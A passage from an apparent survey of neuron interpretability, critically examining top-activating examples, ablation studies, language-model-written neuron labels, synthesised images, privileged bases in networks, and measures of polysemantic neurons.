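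Within a single source of text, the examples at the top of a neuron's activation range can also differ from the rest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how neurons in several language models respond to news stories. In Llama-3.2-3B, stories about microprocessors produced typical activations in neuron 1525. Stories about the business side of technology, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, produced activations near the upper end of its range, and stories with elements of sport or world news produced activations near the lower end. Someone who saw only the upper end might have called it a business neuron.

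Haider and colleagues propose labelling ranges of activation instead of whole neurons. If a neuron's activations for a concept have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they assign the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ to that concept, where τ sets the width. In their experiments, suppressing a concept only within its range disturbed other concepts by up to 25 percentage points less than silencing the whole neuron. But the ranges overlap, especially for neurons that are not strongly associated with any concept, so an activation within the "technology" range does not guarantee that the story is about technology.

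A label is more reliable when it is based on examples from the whole range of activations and from more than one collection of inputs. This applies to images too. The pictures that most strongly activated one neuron wrongly suggested the label "sofa", when the neuron responded to living rooms.

### Cases of the concept that the neuron misses

A list of top inputs doesn't show the cases in which the concept is present but the neuron is inactive. Finding those cases requires starting from inputs that contain the concept. In their kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues did this for neuron 314, which matched parts of windows. They took 800 generated kitchens in which windows covered more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they did not. They predicted a large window whenever the neuron's highest activation exceeded 8.03, and were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

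Yet the generator often produced large windows without activating neuron 314. If the errors were split evenly between the two groups, the rule would have missed about 174 of the 800 kitchens with large windows. Bau and colleagues suggest that other neurons can also produce windows. If a window appears while neuron 314 is inactive, switching that neuron off cannot remove the window.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed windows from false alarms, so it is more informative to report both the share of the neuron's activity that falls on windows and the share of windows that activate it. The next step is to examine the windows it misses. If they have something in common, a narrower label may fit better. If they don't, the concept is probably spread over several neurons, and labeling the group would be more accurate than labeling any one of them.

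### Whether the network uses the neuron

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that highly activating examples give only correlational explanations. The usual causal test is ablation, but its result depends heavily on what one measures afterwards.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

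selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that is active for one class only has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from three classifiers and measured the damage to overall performance. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than the rest. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons could be misleading, and that selectivity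 might harm a network.

This is compatible with the ablations of Bau and colleagues, in which removing 20 neurons left a network hardly able to recognise a particular kind of scene. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found both results in the same network, an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. When they removed neuron 115, which responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

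Overall accuracy is the average over all classes, so a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. A neuron can therefore be essential for recognizing two or three kinds of scene without noticeably affecting the average. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy in at least one class by more than 10 points. A neuron's selectivity predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest drop in any one class fairly well.

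Judging a neuron by whichever of the 365 classes loses the most accuracy when it is removed exaggerates its importance, because with 200 test photographs per class, accuracy on some classes will fall by chance. But chance would not explain which classes are affected. For example, removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

The studies also differ in what they mean by a match. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes the network had to tell apart, and they say they did not measure selectivity for features. A neuron for snow would help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and other winter scenes, so its class selectivity would be low. The neurons that best matched a concept in Bau and colleagues' study also tended to matter for many kinds of scene.

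Ablation can also mislead us when neurons are redundant. Suppose a later layer recognises a bed whenever the activations of two neurons add up to more than 1, and each neuron has an activation of 2 when a bed is present. If we remove either neuron, the sum is still 2, so the layer still recognises the bed. If we remove both, the network can no longer recognise beds. If we tested only one neuron at a time, we would conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection to single-neuron ablation in general.

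The remedy is to remove neurons in groups and measure accuracy on each class separately. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most informative neurons for a scene, accuracy on that scene fell by about 28 percentage points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, whereas removing random neurons had almost no effect. The value that replaces a neuron's activation also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its average activation harmed performance more than fixing it at zero.

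Ablation can only show what a trained network relies on. To test whether networks need selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases selectivity impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this with evidence that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. So a bed neuron can be important to one network even though another could learn the same task without it.

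### Rival descriptions

A label can also seem right because nobody has compared it with a better one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with a neuron that is active on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Label | Share of the active cases that fit the label | Share of the cases fitting the label that are active | IoU |
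|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The label "animal" does as well as "pet" if we check only the images that activate the neuron, and "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet" if we check only the images that fit the label. To single out "pet", we need a measure that uses both sets of images, such as IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures, drawn from earlier studies and standard statistics, for these weaknesses. They took a correct label and made it too narrow, by randomly deleting half of the cases marked as fitting it, or too broad, by marking twice as many cases. A usable measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five did so reliably, including IoU and correlation. Judging a label only by the most active inputs never revealed the extra cases. Network dissection uses IoU,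 which counts in its favour, but it can only compare the labels on its list.

#### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the words that fitted its label, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label.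 One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels had scored well because each score came from only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating passages all contain "2000", so the error will show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that correlation fails to detect overly broad labels when half of the sample consists of strongly activating examples, although it passes their tests on evenly sampled inputs.

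Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons influence what the model writes. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with the values those neurons have when the prompt mentions the year 2000 instead. If the neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. In tasks involving verbs, places and times, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. They had more effect than random neurons in tasks involving numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect in every task, so the model did have neurons that mattered for these concepts, but choosing neurons by label mostly missed them. Even with the correlated neurons, hundreds had to be changed, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing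 a single neuron changed the answer.

Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a neuron labeled "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" should activate on 1995.

More recent methods make the comparison harder to pass. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns learned features in image networks, gives the labelling model weakly activating images for contrast, or versions of the same image rebuilt with the feature turned down and up. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests a label on 40 generated texts that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. The second group has to be completely unrelated to the label, so a neuron that responds to pets in general could pass with the label "dog", because the test would include no texts about cats. In a separate test, a language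 model is given a text that activates the neuron and has to pick the right description out of five. The other four describe different components, so the test shows whether the label distinguishes this neuron from others, but not whether the neuron has a better label.

#### Synthesised images

A synthesised image avoids the vagueness of words, but it can also describe a neuron wrongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the synthesised images show arbitrary content, while the network classifies photographs almost exactly as before. Few networks have probably been altered this way, so their test of an unaltered InceptionV1 is more important. They synthesised an image for each neuron in the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. They then compared the activations that this image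 produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class.

On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored about 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a flower would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthesised image does activate the cat neuron, but largely through different neurons than a photograph of a cat would. Geirhos and colleagues tested only one method of synthesis this way, and only for neurons in the last layer, so the result may not apply equally to neurons in the middle of a network.

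They also proved a limit on any method that predicts a neuron's activations from its two extremes. Suppose we know the images that activate a neuron most and least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. If we guess the midpoint for every other image, we are never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, the two extreme images cannot guarantee a smaller error, because another neuron could have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between. This is a worst-case limit, and the participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study did learn something from synthesised images.

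Researchers have since tried to make the images more natural. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, guide the synthesis with statistics from real images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, no longer look for the single most activating image. They draw many images x from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · e^(β·s(x)) ÷ Z,

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and as β increases, strongly activating ones become more common. They proved that, for the same average activation, these images stay at least as close to the natural distribution as a selection of all images above a threshold. A threshold also tends to select images that barely pass it, so a small change can replace many of the examples.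 They tried the method on learned features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, and not on single neurons.

Synthesised images that look more natural should make it easier to see what raises a neuron's activation. They still do not show how many cases the neuron misses or whether later layers use it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images alongside real examples to explore what a neuron might represent, but not to confirm it.

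## Whether neurons are special directions

Each test in the previous section starts with a neuron and looks for a label that fits it. But a neuron is one of infinitely many directions in a layer, and there is a simple argument that it is no more likely than any other direction to match a concept. If that were true, random combinations of neurons would include just as many detectors for airplanes and trees, and there would be no special reason to study single neurons.

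### The rotation argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Later layers use a layer's activations only through weighted sums.
2. If we rotate the activations, the next layer can undo the rotation by changing its weights.
3. The same information and the same outputs can therefore exist in a network in which no neuron matches a concept.

To rotate the activations is to turn all the points in the activation space around the origin together, so that the distances between them stay the same. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for dogs and one for cars. A dog produces the activations (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1). If we rotate by 45 degrees, the activations a₁ and a₂ become

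0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂ and 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂,

where 0.71 is the square root of ½, rounded. Before the rotation, the next layer read off dogs with the weights (1, 0) and cars with the weights (0, 1). Rotating these weights by the same 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for dogs and (−0.71, 0.71) for cars, and the sums come out as before:

| In the patch | Original activations | Rotated activations | Sum for "dog" | Sum for "car" |
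|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 |

The second neuron is now equally active for dogs and cars, and most active when a patch contains both, yet the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The same works for any number of neurons. If a is the list of activations, W the next layer's weights and Q any rotation, then

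(WQᵀ)(Qa) = Wa,

because Qᵀ turns everything back.

This proves that a network can perform well without neurons that match concepts, but trained networks may still have such neurons. Whether training favours the neurons' directions is an empirical question, which can be tested by rotating a network's axes at random and comparing how many match a concept before and after. If training did not favour those directions, the rotation would make no difference to that number, on average.

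### Random directions, judged by eye and by count

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons by looking at the images that activated each most strongly. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random combination shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the photographs for random combinations also seemed to belong together as much as those for single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual neurons.

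Their evidence was a few rows of images, without ratings or counts. They cautioned that such images do not explain what happens on other inputs. The BERT study showed that people easily find patterns in top examples, so coherent images are also weak evidence that a random direction is meaningful.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used network dissection to test the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, which they took as the default assumption. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, randomly rotated their axes, and counted how many distinct concepts had a detector before and after. The count was 80% lower after the rotation. They also tried partial rotations, which move each axis only part of the way, and the count fell gradually as the rotation grew. A small rotation leaves each axis close to its original neuron, so we would expect this gradual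 fall if the matches came from the neurons themselves.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets. The number of detectors dropped in both, and dropped more in the network trained on scenes, which had more detectors before the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn to use rotated activations. The formula above guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They took a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze its lower layers, and reset and retrained the top three. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with randomly rotated ones. The upper layers could therefore use the information almost equally well in either form, even though far fewer of the rotated axes matched a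 concept.

The disagreement with the 2013 study arises largely because the two studies judged directions differently. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a random combination of neurons looked like a very consistent set of heads, but the combination's IoU with heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Someone who judged only by the top images would have rated the combination and the neuron about equally.

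Dissection also has biases. If random directions respond more often than neurons do to things missing from the list of concepts, the 80% overstates the difference. A direction whose score fell from 5% to 3% would also drop out of the count because of the 4% cut-off, even though its match had only become weaker, so 80% fewer detectors does not mean that the average match is 80% worse. The count includes each concept only once, so it also falls when several directions come to match the same concept.

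None of these problems is a clear reason to dismiss the result. People compiled the list of concepts from existing image labels, without reference to AlexNet's neurons, so there is no obvious reason it would favour one set of axes over another unless the neurons line up better with the concepts people label. The test is good evidence that they do, but weaker evidence that random directions are meaningless.

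### Why training may favour the neurons

The rotation argument leaves out one step. A neuron applies a simple function, called a nonlinearity, to its weighted sum before passing on the result. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example above, we rotated the activations after this step, which is why a car could produce −0.71, a number no ReLU neuron can output.

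To get neurons that produce a rotated code themselves, we would have to rotate the sums before the ReLU. A dog would still give (0.71, 0.71), but a car would now give (0, 0.71). The next layer could use the weights (1.41, 0) for dogs and (−1.41, 1.41) for cars, which give the right answer for either one alone. But when the patch contains both, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the next layer's sums are zero for dogs and two for cars. No other weights would help, because only these give the right answers for a dog alone and a car alone.

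Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found the same problem in a trained network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy. They rotated the sums in the first layer before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the damage, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. The 51.7% of Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this result because they rotated the activations after the nonlinearity, where the next weights can reverse the rotation.

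*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) states that a change A before the nonlinearity σ is harmless if some change B after it has the same effect, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every list of sums z. The next layer can then undo B. Reordering the neurons always meets this condition when σ acts on each neuron separately. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron by a positive number also meets it. The order of the neurons is therefore arbitrary, as is their scale with ReLU, but in general one cannot mix neurons freely.

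Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when the network's architecture makes its directions different from the rest. They say the nonlinearity breaks the symmetry between directions, which may encourage features to line up with neurons. One plausible reason is that a neuron devoted to dogs can use its ReLU to cut off weak evidence of dogs without affecting the signal for cars. But they warn that a privileged basis only encourages this alignment, and that features often don't line up with neurons.

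One can test whether the nonlinearity causes the alignment by changing the directions it acts along. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, using a version of the tanh nonlinearity that acts along chosen directions instead of on each neuron. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and did not align with the neurons. The layer Bird examined had no nonlinearity immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

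In a second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh, applied to each number separately, with

tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖,

which changes only the length ‖x‖ of the list of numbers x and treats every direction alike. The two functions agree exactly along the axes. With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes, whereas with the symmetrical version they stayed spread out. This is direct evidence of a causal effect, though only in small networks from which Bird had removed other influences. In larger networks, other parts of the training may strengthen or weaken it. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would explain why they found fewer detectors in networks that use it.

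### Whether different networks find the same neurons

If the neuron axes are special, we might expect separately trained networks to learn similar neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that under certain conditions they must. Suppose two ReLU networks perform the same task, and a linear formula converts one network's sums into the other's at two adjacent layers. Each neuron creates a kink in the next layer's values where it switches on, and no linear formula can remove a kink. So if the task uses every kink, the neurons must match one to one, apart from their scale. If the task needs at least m such neurons in a layer of d, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match. With 400 of 512 neurons needed, that is 78%.

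The proof is about agreement between networks, so the neurons they share need not match any human concept. It also assumes that the networks already agree closely, although Yamins and Nayebi have a version for approximate agreement.

The neurons of separately trained networks match only partly. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that networks trained from different random starting points matched better neuron by neuron than after a rotation. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found the same consistency across networks with different architectures and learning objectives. However, Brown and colleagues found that two networks trained from different starting points were far from a one-to-one match, and that making the networks wider barely improved it. At all but the smallest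 width, two trained networks matched less closely than two random ones. A network can therefore depend heavily on its own neurons even though another set would have worked equally well.

Networks that share axes may also perform better. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. Those that matched were more accurate, especially when the researchers applied the condition to deeper layers. But the alignment score also depends on the layer's activations as a whole, so training networks to avoid the reference's axes may have made them differ from it in other ways too.

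### Layers where the rotation argument holds

Some parts of a network have no nonlinearity of this kind. Transformers, which include language models and many newer image classifiers, keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each piece of text or patch of an image. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and adds its results through another. If we rotate the stream and adjust all these weights to match, the outputs stay the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore give the stream as an example of a layer without a privileged basis. The 768 numbers that the BERT study treated as neurons are of this type, which may help explain why they looked no more meaningful than random directions.

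In practice, the stream's axes are not interchangeable either. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 1,280 numbers in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these reached extreme values, whereas a feature in a random direction would be spread thinly over all 1,280. Yet rotating the whole trained model hardly changed its performance. They also trained models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so the original model did not need its special axes.

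Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, a widely used training procedure that scales the update to each weight separately. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a small language model with Adam and again with a simpler procedure that treats all directions alike. Their measure of extreme values is about zero when no axis stands out. It exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with the simpler procedure, which needed about 16 times as many steps to do equally well. Both studies measured how large the numbers were and did not examine what they represented.

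de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the second of these. For each of several properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they found the single axis of the residual stream that correlated best with it, then checked the correlation on new examples. Across 12 models, the original axes beat randomly rotated ones by between 0.02 and 0.05 on average, depending on the property. When they compared pairs of models trained from different starting points, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew as training went on.

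They also looked for the best possible rotation, which did far better than the original axes in every model. Random directions are a low standard of comparison. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes a little of everything the layer represents. A neuron can easily be more meaningful than such a mixture without being the best direction for any concept. de Varda and colleagues report that the neurons of image networks come much closer to the best rotation than the axes of language models do (scores for the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 appear later). But they stress that a privileged axis need not stand for only one thing. Neuron 55 in InceptionV1 could be far better than a random direction at picking out cats and still respond to cars.

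## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron like number 55 polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. How we classify a neuron depends on what we count as one concept, and on whether we consider only what activates the neuron or also how the network uses its activation.

Olah and colleagues use the first kind of evidence. In their glossary, they define a polysemantic feature as one that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. They treat it as a type of "multifaceted" feature, which responds to several different cases, related or not.

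Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. Applied to images, their definition says that a neuron is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, c₁ and c₂, for which both of these are true:

1. The neuron is strongly active on images of c₁ and on images of c₂.
2. Changing those activations changes what the network does about c₁ and about c₂.

The whiskers and car fronts synthesised for neuron 55 are evidence only for the first condition. To check the second, we could silence the neuron on photographs of cats and see whether the network's scores for cat breeds fall, then do the same with cars. If only the cat scores fell, the neuron would be polysemantic by the first definition but not by the second.

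Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection amounts to 25 connections that we cannot consider separately.

### What counts as one concept

Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if the concepts it responds to are unrelated, whereas Barez and colleagues require only that they be distinct. Cats and dogs, for example, are distinct but closely related. A neuron that responds to both would count as monosemantic if we sort animals into mammals and others, but as polysemantic if we sort them by species.

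Even with the causal condition, whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on which concepts we use. Removing neuron 115, the bed neuron in the AlexNet scene classifier, lowered accuracy on both bedrooms and youth hostels. The neuron is polysemantic if our concepts are kinds of scene, because it is active on two of them and affects how the network classifies both. But if our concepts are objects, it has one meaning, "bed", which the network uses to recognise both kinds of scene.

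With a loose enough criterion, almost any network will appear highly polysemantic. Haider and colleagues counted a neuron in a language model as polysemantic if it was among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the sets of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, well above the 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to talk of films and actors would be in both sets, and few people would say that it has two meanings.

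### One object from several angles

InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, one group of neurons detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Neurons in a later layer respond to both. These later neurons are multifaceted, but Olah and colleagues do not count them as polysemantic because both cases are dog heads.

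A single neuron can respond to images that look very different from one another. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied output neurons in a version of AlexNet, each trained to represent a specific class. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and used each average as the starting point for a synthesised image. For the "grocery store" neuron, the synthesised images showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network gave some of these images higher confidence scores for figs or custard apples than for a grocery store.

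Someone who found the same neuron in a middle layer, without its label, might well call it polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues also looked at middle layers and found neurons with several facets at every level, with more facets in the later layers. Their method cannot distinguish neurons that combine views of one thing from those that combine unrelated things, because it groups images by similarity and both kinds of neuron produce dissimilar groups.

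### "Water or river but not blue"

Network dissection gives each neuron one label from a list, so it cannot describe a neuron that responds to several things or to only some cases of a concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a logical formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using 1,105 labelled concepts. The search works as follows:

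1. Score every concept by its IoU with the neuron's strongest 0.5% of activations, and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT, and score the new formulas.
3. Keep the best ten again, and repeat up to a maximum length.

For neuron 483, the search proceeded like this:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| river | 8% |
| water | 14% |
| water OR river | 15% |
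| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 16% |

The neuron seems to respond to water that isn't blue, so the final formula does not describe a polysemantic neuron, even though it contains three concepts. "Water" and "river" label much the same thing, and "not blue" narrows them down, which Mu and Andreas call specialisation. However, the last two steps improve the match by only two percentage points, so IoU alone is weak evidence that the colour matters.

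Keeping only ten formulas at each step makes the search feasible. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of length three, but each step scores only about 33,000. The search can miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may do well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) avoids this by calculating the highest IoU that any extension of a formula could reach and discarding the formula if that is too low. The paper found that when the labelled concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from the original type of search were not the best available.

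Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 5.9% to 9.9%. Some improvement was expected, because the best longer formula can't score lower than the best short one. Even the longer formulas left most of the area unmatched. Still, the longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", but its formula also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, which suggests that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general.

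Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. One polysemantic neuron had the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". With a sample of this size, the true share of polysemantic neurons could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower, and people may also disagree about which concepts are related.

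### A concept with no word for it

Images showed that neuron 102 in the same network responds to vertical rails. The list of concepts had no label for these, and the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks polysemantic. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas found meaningful, 28 were like this, with formulas that joined largely unrelated words for things that look alike. Counting these neurons as polysemantic, based on their formulas alone, would have raised the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

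If a neuron responds to several objects, we can test whether it detects a feature they share by showing the network that feature without those objects, and those objects without the feature. A neuron that detects rails should be active on a staircase or a fence, and inactive on a cradle with solid sides. Olah and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons that seemed to detect curves. They drew curves at many angles and on different backgrounds. Each neuron was active only on curves near a particular angle, and was not strongly active on straight lines or sharp corners.

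This works as long as a person can point to the shared element. If we also accept concepts that have no human description, as Barez and colleagues do, it becomes hard to prove that any neuron is polysemantic, since cats and car fronts might share something that matters to the network but that no person can see. A claim that they do needs evidence, such as correctly predicting which new images will activate the neuron.

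### A score for polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace judgement by eye with a score, which they call PSI. They computed it for neurons in the last two stages of a ResNet-50 classifier, using images from 200 classes:

1. Find the 50 image crops that activate the neuron most.
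2. Use CLIP to turn each crop into a list of 512 numbers, so that crops with similar content get similar lists.
3. Sort the crops into between two and five clusters, choosing the number that separates them best. The separation is S, the average over all crops of (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is a crop's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.
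4. Measure how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the images. This is Q.
5. Compare the centre of each cluster with 1,602 phrases, and take the gap between the best match and the second best. The average gap is D.
6. Recompute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data, and use these to express the real score as z, its distance from the random average in standard deviations.

The index is then

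PSI = σ(z_S) · σ(z_Q) · σ(z_D), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The three scores are multiplied, so a neuron must do well on each to get a high total score. A neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125. Gupta and Kumar report that a real neuron outscores a randomised one 98.7% of the time in the last stage and 94.0% of the time in the stage before, although one sentence of their article gives 59.9% for the last stage.

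Gupta and Kumar's randomisation for S has a flaw. They describe it as a random rotation of the crops' numbers, but a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, and S depends only on distances. The randomised versions should therefore have almost the same S as the real data. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that S alone perfectly separates real neurons from randomised ones in the last stage, a result that the procedure they describe could not produce.

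The score also doesn't fully match the definition. Q and D are higher when clusters follow class labels and have unambiguous names, but neither measures whether the clusters are unrelated to each other. A neuron for dogs whose crops fall into poodles and sheepdogs could score highly on all three parts. This affects one of their main findings, that neurons in the last stage are more polysemantic than those in the stage before. Neurons for whole objects match class labels more easily than neurons for textures, so the scores might rise with depth even if the neurons were no more polysemantic.

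The rankings are also unstable. When 40 crops were used instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. Changing CLIP's text encoder produced values of D that had a correlation of only 0.21 with the first set. The index may be useful for finding candidates to inspect, but it is not a reliable measure of how polysemantic a neuron is.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting new content over the part of an image that activated the neuron most. Content from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's usual range. Content from the neuron's other cluster and content chosen for an unrelated neuron both lowered it. They take this as confirmation that the clusters are real. But the drop for the other cluster is puzzling, because we would expect a neuron that responds to two things to be activated by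 either. Perhaps the pasted content clashed with its new surroundings. The experiment also doesn't meet the causal condition, which requires changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the network's answers.

### Separating the meanings by what feeds the neuron

A neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars probably gets its input from different neurons in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split neurons in the next-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most, they estimate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

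Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is an activation and the derivative gives the effect of neuron i on neuron k. They then sort the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to whichever cluster has the more similar contributions. The network itself does not change.

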